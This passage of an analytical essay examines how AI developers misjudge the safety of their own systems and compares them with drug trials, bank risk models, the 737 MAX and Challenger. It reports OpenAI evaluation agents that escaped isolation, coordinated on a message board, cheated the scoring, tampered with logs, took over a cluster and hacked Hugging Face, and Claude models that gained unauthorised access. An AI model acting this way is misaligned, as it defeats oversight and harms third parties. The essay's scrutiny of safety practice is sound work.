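Anthropic then used another model to screen everything people had typed during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the models. Staff read those 62 and found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

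Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months to make such a weapon, which makes the result more reassuring. If the screening caught half of all harmful conversations and an attacker had 20 of them, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. But this assumes that each miss is independent, and someone who made every request sound innocent might have evaded the screening every time.

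Anthropic had tested the strength of its filters more carefully than it had checked where they ran. The $45,000 rewards could help find weaknesses in the filters, but not the fact that 50,000 people had no filters at all. When some people aren't covered, strengthening the filters may help little. Suppose filters stop 99% of the dangerous requests they check, but a tenth of all dangerous requests come from people the filters don't cover. About 10.9% of dangerous requests will get through (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1). If the filters stopped 99.9% instead, about 10.1% would still get through.

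Besides correcting its February rating, Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it did not know about. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the right concern and added that Anthropic's mistakes often last a long time and affect many people. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted the company to another mistake. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had not noticed it on its own.

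### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities and ran them on isolated computers that it had "tested and validated". OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

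The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, largely to find ways to cheat on the evaluation. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | One team saw some of this late in the month |
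| July 4 to 8 | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Treated this as a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations |
| July 8 to 12 | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
| July 13 to 19 | Gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert on July 19 led to an investigation |
| July 20 and 21 | | Connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

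Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that unknown autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and that OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agents were its own. OpenAI had not known about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

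OpenAI now requires its monitors to run on all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

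OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates what monitoring could have done in July, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. But no monitor was running at the time, and even a weaker one could have caught something.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI for a total of six days. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

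OpenAI limited the investigation to July 7 to 13, a period that includes the break-in but not the warning signs in May or most of the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew beforehand and why nobody raised the alarm.

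### Was the attack foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

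OpenAI isolated the test computers, so it must have foreseen that a model trying to hack its way through a test might try to leave the test. It was harder to predict that hundreds of separate agents would find one another and attack another company together. One of the outside investigators published a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on Planned Obsolescence.

By late May, however, OpenAI had more than general predictions. One of its teams had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet. The leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not understand how important this was, and OpenAI now says that some early signs should have led to a faster response. OpenAI's test results also contained a clue, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models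 had ever solved. California's claim is therefore stronger for July than for early May, before anyone had seen the agents cooperate.

Anthropic's experience partly supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations run by a third party. The earliest was in April 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large security programme that began the same month and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but overlooked evaluations. For most evaluations, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

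Two rival developers thus made much the same mistake. Each had monitored its staff's use of AI agents more closely than its hacking tests, in which models had fewer safeguards and strong incentives to get around obstacles. OpenAI's mistake therefore looks less unusual, but it may still have been avoidable, since rivals can overlook the same risk.

### Precautions that may have been unnecessary

Developers can also overstate danger. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. OpenAI released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University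 graduates had already released their own copy in August.

No widespread harm followed, so OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of this model. The staged release made that easier to find out, because at each stage OpenAI could compare the harms it feared with what people did with a slightly more capable model.

In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards, including the filters that later failed to cover its contractors. This decision is harder to judge. The company said only that it could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had an unprotected version of Opus 4 scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as high, below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic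 had set, and every participant made critical mistakes.

The precaution may have been necessary despite these results, because Opus 4's true score could have been above the threshold. The threshold ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way for the model's 63%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, with a margin of 11 points, clearly below the threshold. Anthropic's different decisions for the two models fit these scores. In February 2026, the company still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed.

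When safeguards are in place, a year without harm is only weak evidence against a warning that a model is dangerous, because the safeguards are supposed to prevent that harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model has a 50% chance of causing serious harm in a year without safeguards and a 1% chance with them, while a safe model never causes any. After a year without harm, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 5% if there were no safeguards, but only to 9.9% if there were.

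The gap in Anthropic's filters accidentally tested what happens without them, but the test was weak. Very few people want to build the kind of weapon the filters guard against, so probably nobody would have tried even if the models were dangerous. If one contractor in a million would have tried, there is a 95% chance that none of the 50,000 contractors did.

It is fairer to judge a precaution by whether its expected benefits outweighed its drawbacks, given what the developer knew at the time. Filters can block legitimate biologists, which is why Anthropic offered so many exemptions to a life sciences company. If the possible harm is more than 100 times as bad as the precaution's drawbacks, a 1% chance of preventing it justifies the precaution. A developer that follows this rule may raise 99 false alarms for every real one, and each false alarm will look like excess caution afterwards.

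### Disagreement behind the official view

OpenAI's testers disagreed with GPT-4o's release beforehand, but the public learned this only after the model had failed. Reports from 2026 suggest that disagreement inside the leading companies is now much wider. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to more than two dozen sources, these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

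OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to delays it had already accepted in training a recent model. In the replies Mills reports, neither company said how many employees share the doubts.

Two dozen sources show that the disagreement exists but not how common it is, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist and some of the sources worked outside the two companies. Senior staff had also voiced similar fears in public. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". That month, an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly,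 as WDBO (2026) reported.

Official ratings don't show how much a company's experts disagree. When Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models in August, senior people argued for both the old rating and the new one, according to The Next Web, which cited a review by Claude that Anthropic published with the report. If half of a company's experts put the chance of a serious incident at 1% and the other half put it at 19%, the average is 10%, the same as if everyone had said 10%. But when experts are that divided, some of them must be badly wrong, and it would be useful to know which of them had seen the most relevant evidence. A company's stated view may be an average, a majority opinion or the opinion of whoever makes the decision, and outsiders rarely know which.

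### Why incidents are hard to score

Incidents are a poor basis for calculating how often developers are wrong, because people rarely count the releases that went well. California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That would be alarming in 1,000 test runs but much less so in 10 million. The seriousness of each case matters too, and the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give it details of all the incidents the company knew of.

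Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than people who did not know did. The GPT-4o testers now seem to have been right, but their record on other releases also matters. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year, and it did not say what testers had thought of the others. If testers felt that something was slightly off about half of all updates, whether or not anything was wrong, there was a 50% chance that they would say so about the bad one.

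Companies that disclose more incidents look worse. If one developer has ten incidents and discloses nine, while another has thirty and discloses three, the first will seem three times as dangerous although it had a third as many incidents. After Anthropic disclosed its three cases of unauthorised access, Rep. Casar's office sent it an *Oversight letter* regarding security incidents (2026), which raised the possibility of negligence and called for congressional hearings. California's lawsuit against OpenAI likewise uses the company's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring as evidence.

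But candour can also help a company. Anthropic's August report modestly improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company, since he had expected mistakes at least as bad. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have had no such failures, or may not have looked for them. Anthropic itself had not looked closely at its evaluations until OpenAI's disclosure.

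## Self-assessment in medicine, banking, aviation and spaceflight

AI developers have disclosed too few incidents, and too unevenly, to show how often they misjudge their own systems, but older industries have longer records. Drug companies test their own drugs, some banks estimate the risk of their own loans, Boeing did much of the work of certifying its own aircraft, and NASA judged whether its own space shuttle was safe to fly. In each case, researchers or investigators could compare the judgment with other studies, other people's estimates or what happened.

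### Drug and device trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000. In the Cochrane results, a risk ratio above 1 means that the finding was more common in sponsored studies.

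| Finding | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

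About 64% of sponsored studies would favour the product if 50% of other studies did. If both groups tested equally good products, sponsorship would account for about a fifth of the favourable sponsored results (1 − 1/1.27). The figures on harms are too uncertain to support any conclusion.

The sponsored studies looked at least as sound as the others by the usual standards. Cochrane found no difference in how well researchers randomised patients, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or avoided selective reporting. The sponsored studies had better blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. A doctor who checked only these points would have had no reason to trust sponsored studies less.

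A company can follow all these rules and still choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than a competitor's drug. Companies can also describe their results too favourably, which would explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies.

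Part of the gap may arise because companies pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success, so the favourable results would reflect their knowledge. Cochrane could not fully separate this from bias, because it compared studies with one another and not with a known true answer. But better knowledge of a drug would not make a study's conclusions stray further from its results. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, calling the evidence of bias "definitive". That is stronger than Cochrane's own ratings, which were moderate for the evidence on effectiveness and low for the evidence on conclusions.

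### Banks that rated their own loans

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. From 2007, international rules let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital each loan required. The models estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs, so banks benefit from underestimating the risk.

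In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted the new method. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital, and approving them all took years. During that time, the same bank's estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not yet for others. Loans could therefore be compared within a bank, which is easier to interpret than a comparison of the 45 banks with the rest, because the 45 were much larger and may have lent to different kinds of firms.

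This allowed a much fairer comparison. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks, and only one of them has approval for the model it uses. Both banks are estimating the chance that this firm will default in the next year, so neither the firm's finances nor the state of the economy can explain a systematic difference between their estimates. After also allowing for differences between the banks in each year, Behn and colleagues found that estimates for the same firm were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates determined how much capital the bank needed.

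Supervisors first approved the models that had the most data behind them, not the worst ones, so the order of approval is unlikely to have distorted the result. The approved models were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, but they underestimated default risk overall. The thesis students' forecasts also combined good ranking with too much optimism.

Actual defaults exceeded the estimates from approved models every year from 2008 to 2012. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, the banks' estimates closely matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high after that. The table divides the loans under approved models into four equal groups, from safest to riskiest by the banks' own estimates.

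| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the estimate | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The estimates were furthest off for the loans that banks called safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. Using actual defaults would have raised the banks' required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%, compared with their own estimates. Banks shorter of capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year.

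The interest rates suggest that banks knew about the risk. They charged an average of 8.8% on loans under approved models and 7.9% on the others, although they had told supervisors that the first group was safer. However, Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers when a model gained approval, and the problem was worse for loans made after the new rules came in. One possible explanation is that staff left out unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a firm's managers, when they entered information into the model. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

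### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two recently built aircraft. Both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. By 2016, it had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 Max to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

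Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that this rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, counteract it without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure.

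Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could activate MCAS. On the real flights, the same failure also made the control column shake and triggered warnings about speed and altitude. Pilots on both fatal flights, and on a flight the day before the first crash, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The earlier flight landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the system.

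Boeing already had evidence that pilots might react more slowly than it assumed. FAA guidance assumed that they would react within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. No rule required Boeing to share the result.

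Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

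Some important facts did not reach senior people at Boeing either. In 2016 the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. He later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. In 2015 one of the employees acting for the FAA had raised the question of a single sensor failure. Hours after Teal's approval, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the increase in power until after the first crash.

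Democratic staff wrote the House report without Republican staff, as CBS News noted, and its language is harsh. But Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were incorrect. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) also supports the report's main point about oversight. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

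### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of such a disaster at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

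NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two vehicles with their crews. If the risk of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. NASA modified the shuttle after Challenger, so the risk did not stay constant, but no plausible adjustment for that would make the managers' figure credible.

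Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines do not fit well with the idea that people who work closely with a machine judge it best.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines would cause a failure |
|---|---|
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the engines' manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

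People who work closely with a system know more about it, but they can still have a stake in how it is judged. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines at least as well as Marshall's did, but they also had their company's product to defend, and their estimate of the failure risk was about 33 times lower. The managers and the independent engineer were both further from the daily work, and their estimates differed by a factor of at least 1,000. In both pairs, the people with the larger stake in the engines' reputation were much more optimistic.

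These were informal estimates from a few people, so they only suggest a pattern. Feynman himself calculated that unknown problems alone gave a risk of at least 1 in 500. The independent engineer may have been too pessimistic, because the engines never caused the loss of a shuttle in 135 missions. At a risk of 2 in 100, the chance of that would have been only about 7%.

The managers' estimates also conflicted with records they had. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought careful work might reduce the failure rate to less than 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", treating the need for a safe vehicle as evidence that the shuttle was safe.

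Standards also slipped as problems became familiar. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. NASA at first counted any crack in an engine's turbine blades as a failure, but later counted only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

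Feynman found one part of NASA that judged its own work well. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a customer would, and took an adversarial attitude towards the programmers. Staff treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and there had been only about six. He saw none of the gradual self-deception he had seen with the rockets and engines. The testers' job was to find faults, but they worked for the same programme as everyone else, so independence from the organisation was not essential.

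### How the errors arose

The mechanisms differ in who could have noticed the error, and each resembles something that AI developers have done.

| Source of the error | Clearest case | Who could have noticed | A similar case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective design | Trials against a placebo | A careful reader of the study | Meta promoted a leaderboard score from a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it gave developers |
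| A convenient model or measure | German banks' default estimates | Anyone with the loan records | Anthropic's staff survey put every probability below 50% into one answer |
| Incomplete disclosure | The test pilot's ten-second response | Only Boeing's staff | Anthropic publicly wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" while privately thinking two was plausible |
| Information lost on the way up | The shuttle engineers' estimates | Only the engineers and those they told | One OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet weeks before the Hugging Face break-in |

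Outsiders find it especially hard to deal with information that never reaches senior managers, because the person who signs a safety statement may sincerely believe it. Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers had exaggerated to protect their funding or had believed their own figure. If they believed it, threatening to punish them for lying would not have helped, and someone would have had to ask the engineers.

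The Boeing and NASA cases both involved more than one of these problems. Teal did not know about the test result because of poor communication inside Boeing, while the FAA did not know because Boeing failed to disclose it. Disclosure alone would have given the FAA the document but left Teal, the engineer who approved the design, uninformed.

### How far the comparison holds

The evidence from medicine and banking is stronger than that from aviation and spaceflight because it covers many ordinary judgments, including successful ones. Investigators studied the 737 MAX and Challenger because both had ended in disaster, so these cases show how self-assessment can fail but not how often it does. The inspector general noted that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, and it achieved part of that record while delegating work to manufacturers.

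Banks also produce far more outcome data than AI developers. Among 10,000 loans in the safest group, the banks' estimates implied six defaults in a year, but about 53 occurred, an error anyone with those records could see. An AI catastrophe would be much rarer than a loan default, and there may be only a few dozen relevant model releases to learn from.

NASA faced the same difficulty before Challenger was lost in 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. Even if the engineers were right that each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 missions would all succeed, so those successes were hardly any evidence for the managers' view. A developer that has released 24 models without a catastrophe is in much the same position. The eroded seals and cracked blades were better evidence, because they showed that the machine was not working as its designers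 expected. AI developers have comparable warnings, such as the missing filters at Anthropic, but nobody knows how to convert them into a probability of disaster.

The other industries also had more settled measures. Default has a common definition, so two banks' estimates for the same firm can be compared. AI developers write their own thresholds and sometimes revise them, as Anthropic did for novel weapons. NASA also revised its own threshold for turbine blades. But a clear definition was not enough to keep the banks accurate. Outsiders can quickly repeat an AI benchmark, but the loan records were confidential, so few people outside the banks and their supervisors could have checked the estimates.

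AI developers' incentives are also less consistent. Drug companies gain when their products look effective, so they are a good comparison for AI developers' claims about what their models can do. The banks, Boeing and NASA gained by understating risk, so they are a better comparison for claims that a model is below a capability threshold. As with the figures for software overruns, none of these percentages can be used to correct AI developers' estimates.

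Outside regulators made serious mistakes too. German supervisors had approved the models that produced the low estimates. Although the rules required banks to correct a model whose predictions did not match actual defaults, the gap lasted at least five years. Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance, which the NTSB criticised for giving no clear direction on how to allow for several alarms at once. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the 737 MAX's recertification, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

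As a government agency, NASA had no shareholders, but it still had a stake in looking safe because it depended on Congress for money and had a launch schedule to keep.

Replacing self-assessment with a simple rule also has drawbacks. Under the older banking rules, loans in the same broad category required the same capital whatever their risk. Banks could not lower the requirement with optimistic estimates, but they could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in each category. Regulators let banks use their own models to solve that problem.

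## How to adjust a developer's estimate

A reader can adjust an AI developer's claim by working out what it measures and then correcting for the errors that claims of that kind tend to contain. Dates, reported numbers and statements about thresholds each need a different correction. This is better than cutting every claim by the same percentage, which would be hard for developers to manipulate but would share the older banking rules' weakness of treating very different claims alike.

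### What the number measures

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four things an employee could mean by reporting being "four times as productive" with AI.

| Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Serial speed-up | Without AI, how much faster would everyone have to work for the company to do equally well? |
| Parallel speed-up | Without AI, how many times as many staff would the company need? |
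| Speed on current work | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work | What fraction of the work, such as lines of code, does AI do? |

A tenfold serial speed-up raises output far more than a tenfold parallel one, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. The share of work done by AI is the hardest measure to convert into any other. If AI writes 90% of the code, engineers do not become ten times as productive. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that they would then be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

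Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list several such figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the self-reported gains "hard to interpret", though the trend is clearly upward.

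Even an accurate serial figure does not measure the pace of AI progress. In *My picture of the present in AI*, an engineering speed-up of 1.6 times corresponds to overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Cotra's calculation uses two formulas to work back from the overall pace to researchers' speed.

Suppose better methods normally supply a share *a* of the growth in capabilities, and more training compute supplies the rest. If methods start to improve *m* times as fast while training compute grows as before, the overall pace becomes

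P = a·m + (1 − a).

Setting P to 2 gives m = 1 + 1/a, which is 3 if *a* is one half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds.

The second formula is m = L^0.5 × E^0.5, where L is researchers' labour and E is computing power for experiments, each measured relative to its old trend. Cotra held E at 1 and let m range from 2 to 3, so L, which then equals m², ranges from 4 to 9.

We can apply the same formulas to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported on Slack. The square root of 12 is about 3.5, so the overall pace would be 2.2 times the old one if methods normally supply half of the growth, and 2.6 times if they supply two-thirds. Both results are within the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR considered unsurprising, so an employee's report of a 12-fold speed-up and an evaluator's estimate that the overall pace has doubled can both be right.

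Both can also be wrong, because the answer depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 but finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table uses his assumption that better methods account for two-thirds of progress.

| Exponent for labour | Labour speed-up needed to double the overall pace | Overall pace if labour is 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.1 times |
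| 0.55 | 5.3 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times | 1.7 times |

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times the 4 that its staff had reported. Redwood Research was sceptical and noted that another group's model put the requirement at about 8. Greenblatt's formula gives 40 only if the exponent is about 0.25, which is below the values he finds plausible. If the later figures of a 12-fold uplift and a doubling of overall progress are both right, Anthropic had set the requirement far too high, which made its models look further from the threshold than they were. But the staff who said 4 and the staff who said 12 may not have meant the same thing.

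One objection to Cotra's calculation is that faster researchers may be unable to make up for a lack of computing power. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. It is 1 in Cotra's formula, higher if labour can easily replace compute, and 0 if extra labour is useless without extra compute. If the elasticity were 0.5, for example, and the two inputs had equal weight, the formula would become m = 2L/(L + 1) when compute stays on its old trend. In that case m stays below 2 however fast people work, so faster researchers could not double overall progress by themselves, and a measured doubling would need another explanation.

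In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power. When they counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model that power could run, they got −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. Given these results, Cotra's assumption could be too pessimistic or much too optimistic.

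Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If researcher speed and compute for experiments rise by the same factor, m equals that factor, and researchers need to work only 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. A reported speedup of 12 times would then be far too high. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input.

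Developers could narrow this disagreement with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### How to turn a promised date into a range

You can correct a date by collecting earlier promises of the same kind and dividing the time each one took by the time promised. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, and events in *AI 2027* were taking about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as in the scenario. Suppose that nine of ten past promises by AI companies gave ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0, and that the company that made the tenth never delivered.

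The result of a new promise of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the eleven gaps before, between and after these ten results, so it has a 6/11, or 55%, chance of being at least as good as the sixth-best. If a company promises a product in six months, its customers should expect the following.

| Past ratio | Six-month promise becomes | Chance of delivery by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 9% |
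| 1.0 | 6 months | 27% |
| 1.5 | 9 months | 55% |
| 2.2 | 13 months | 73% |
| 3.0 | 18 months | 82% |

Which row to use depends on which mistake would be worse. A customer who can tolerate a delay might plan for nine months, while one who would lose a contract over a delay should plan for 18 or have an alternative ready. Someone preparing defences against a dangerous new ability should use the top of the table, because being ready too late is worse than being ready too early. No row can give 95% confidence, because the list has only ten cases and one of them never ended.

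The range should also change as time passes. If the company has delivered nothing after six months, the three ratios up to 1.0 no longer apply. The median of the remaining seven is 1.8, which suggests delivery almost 11 months after the promise, or nearly five months from now. Of the seven remaining comparable promises, one never came true, so that share has risen from one in ten to one in seven.

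The list should contain the dates companies first announced, and "done" should keep its original meaning. Otherwise a company can improve its record by revising its schedule or settling for an easier goal. Launch dates and forecasts about the whole field also need separate lists.

The correction works best when a developer is honestly optimistic. *From Nobel Prize to project management* attributes poor forecasts to deliberate misrepresentation as well as optimism. A company that knows its customers multiply every time estimate by 1.5 can promise four months when it expects six, so the correction only brings customers back to the company's own estimate.

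### How much weight to give a reported number

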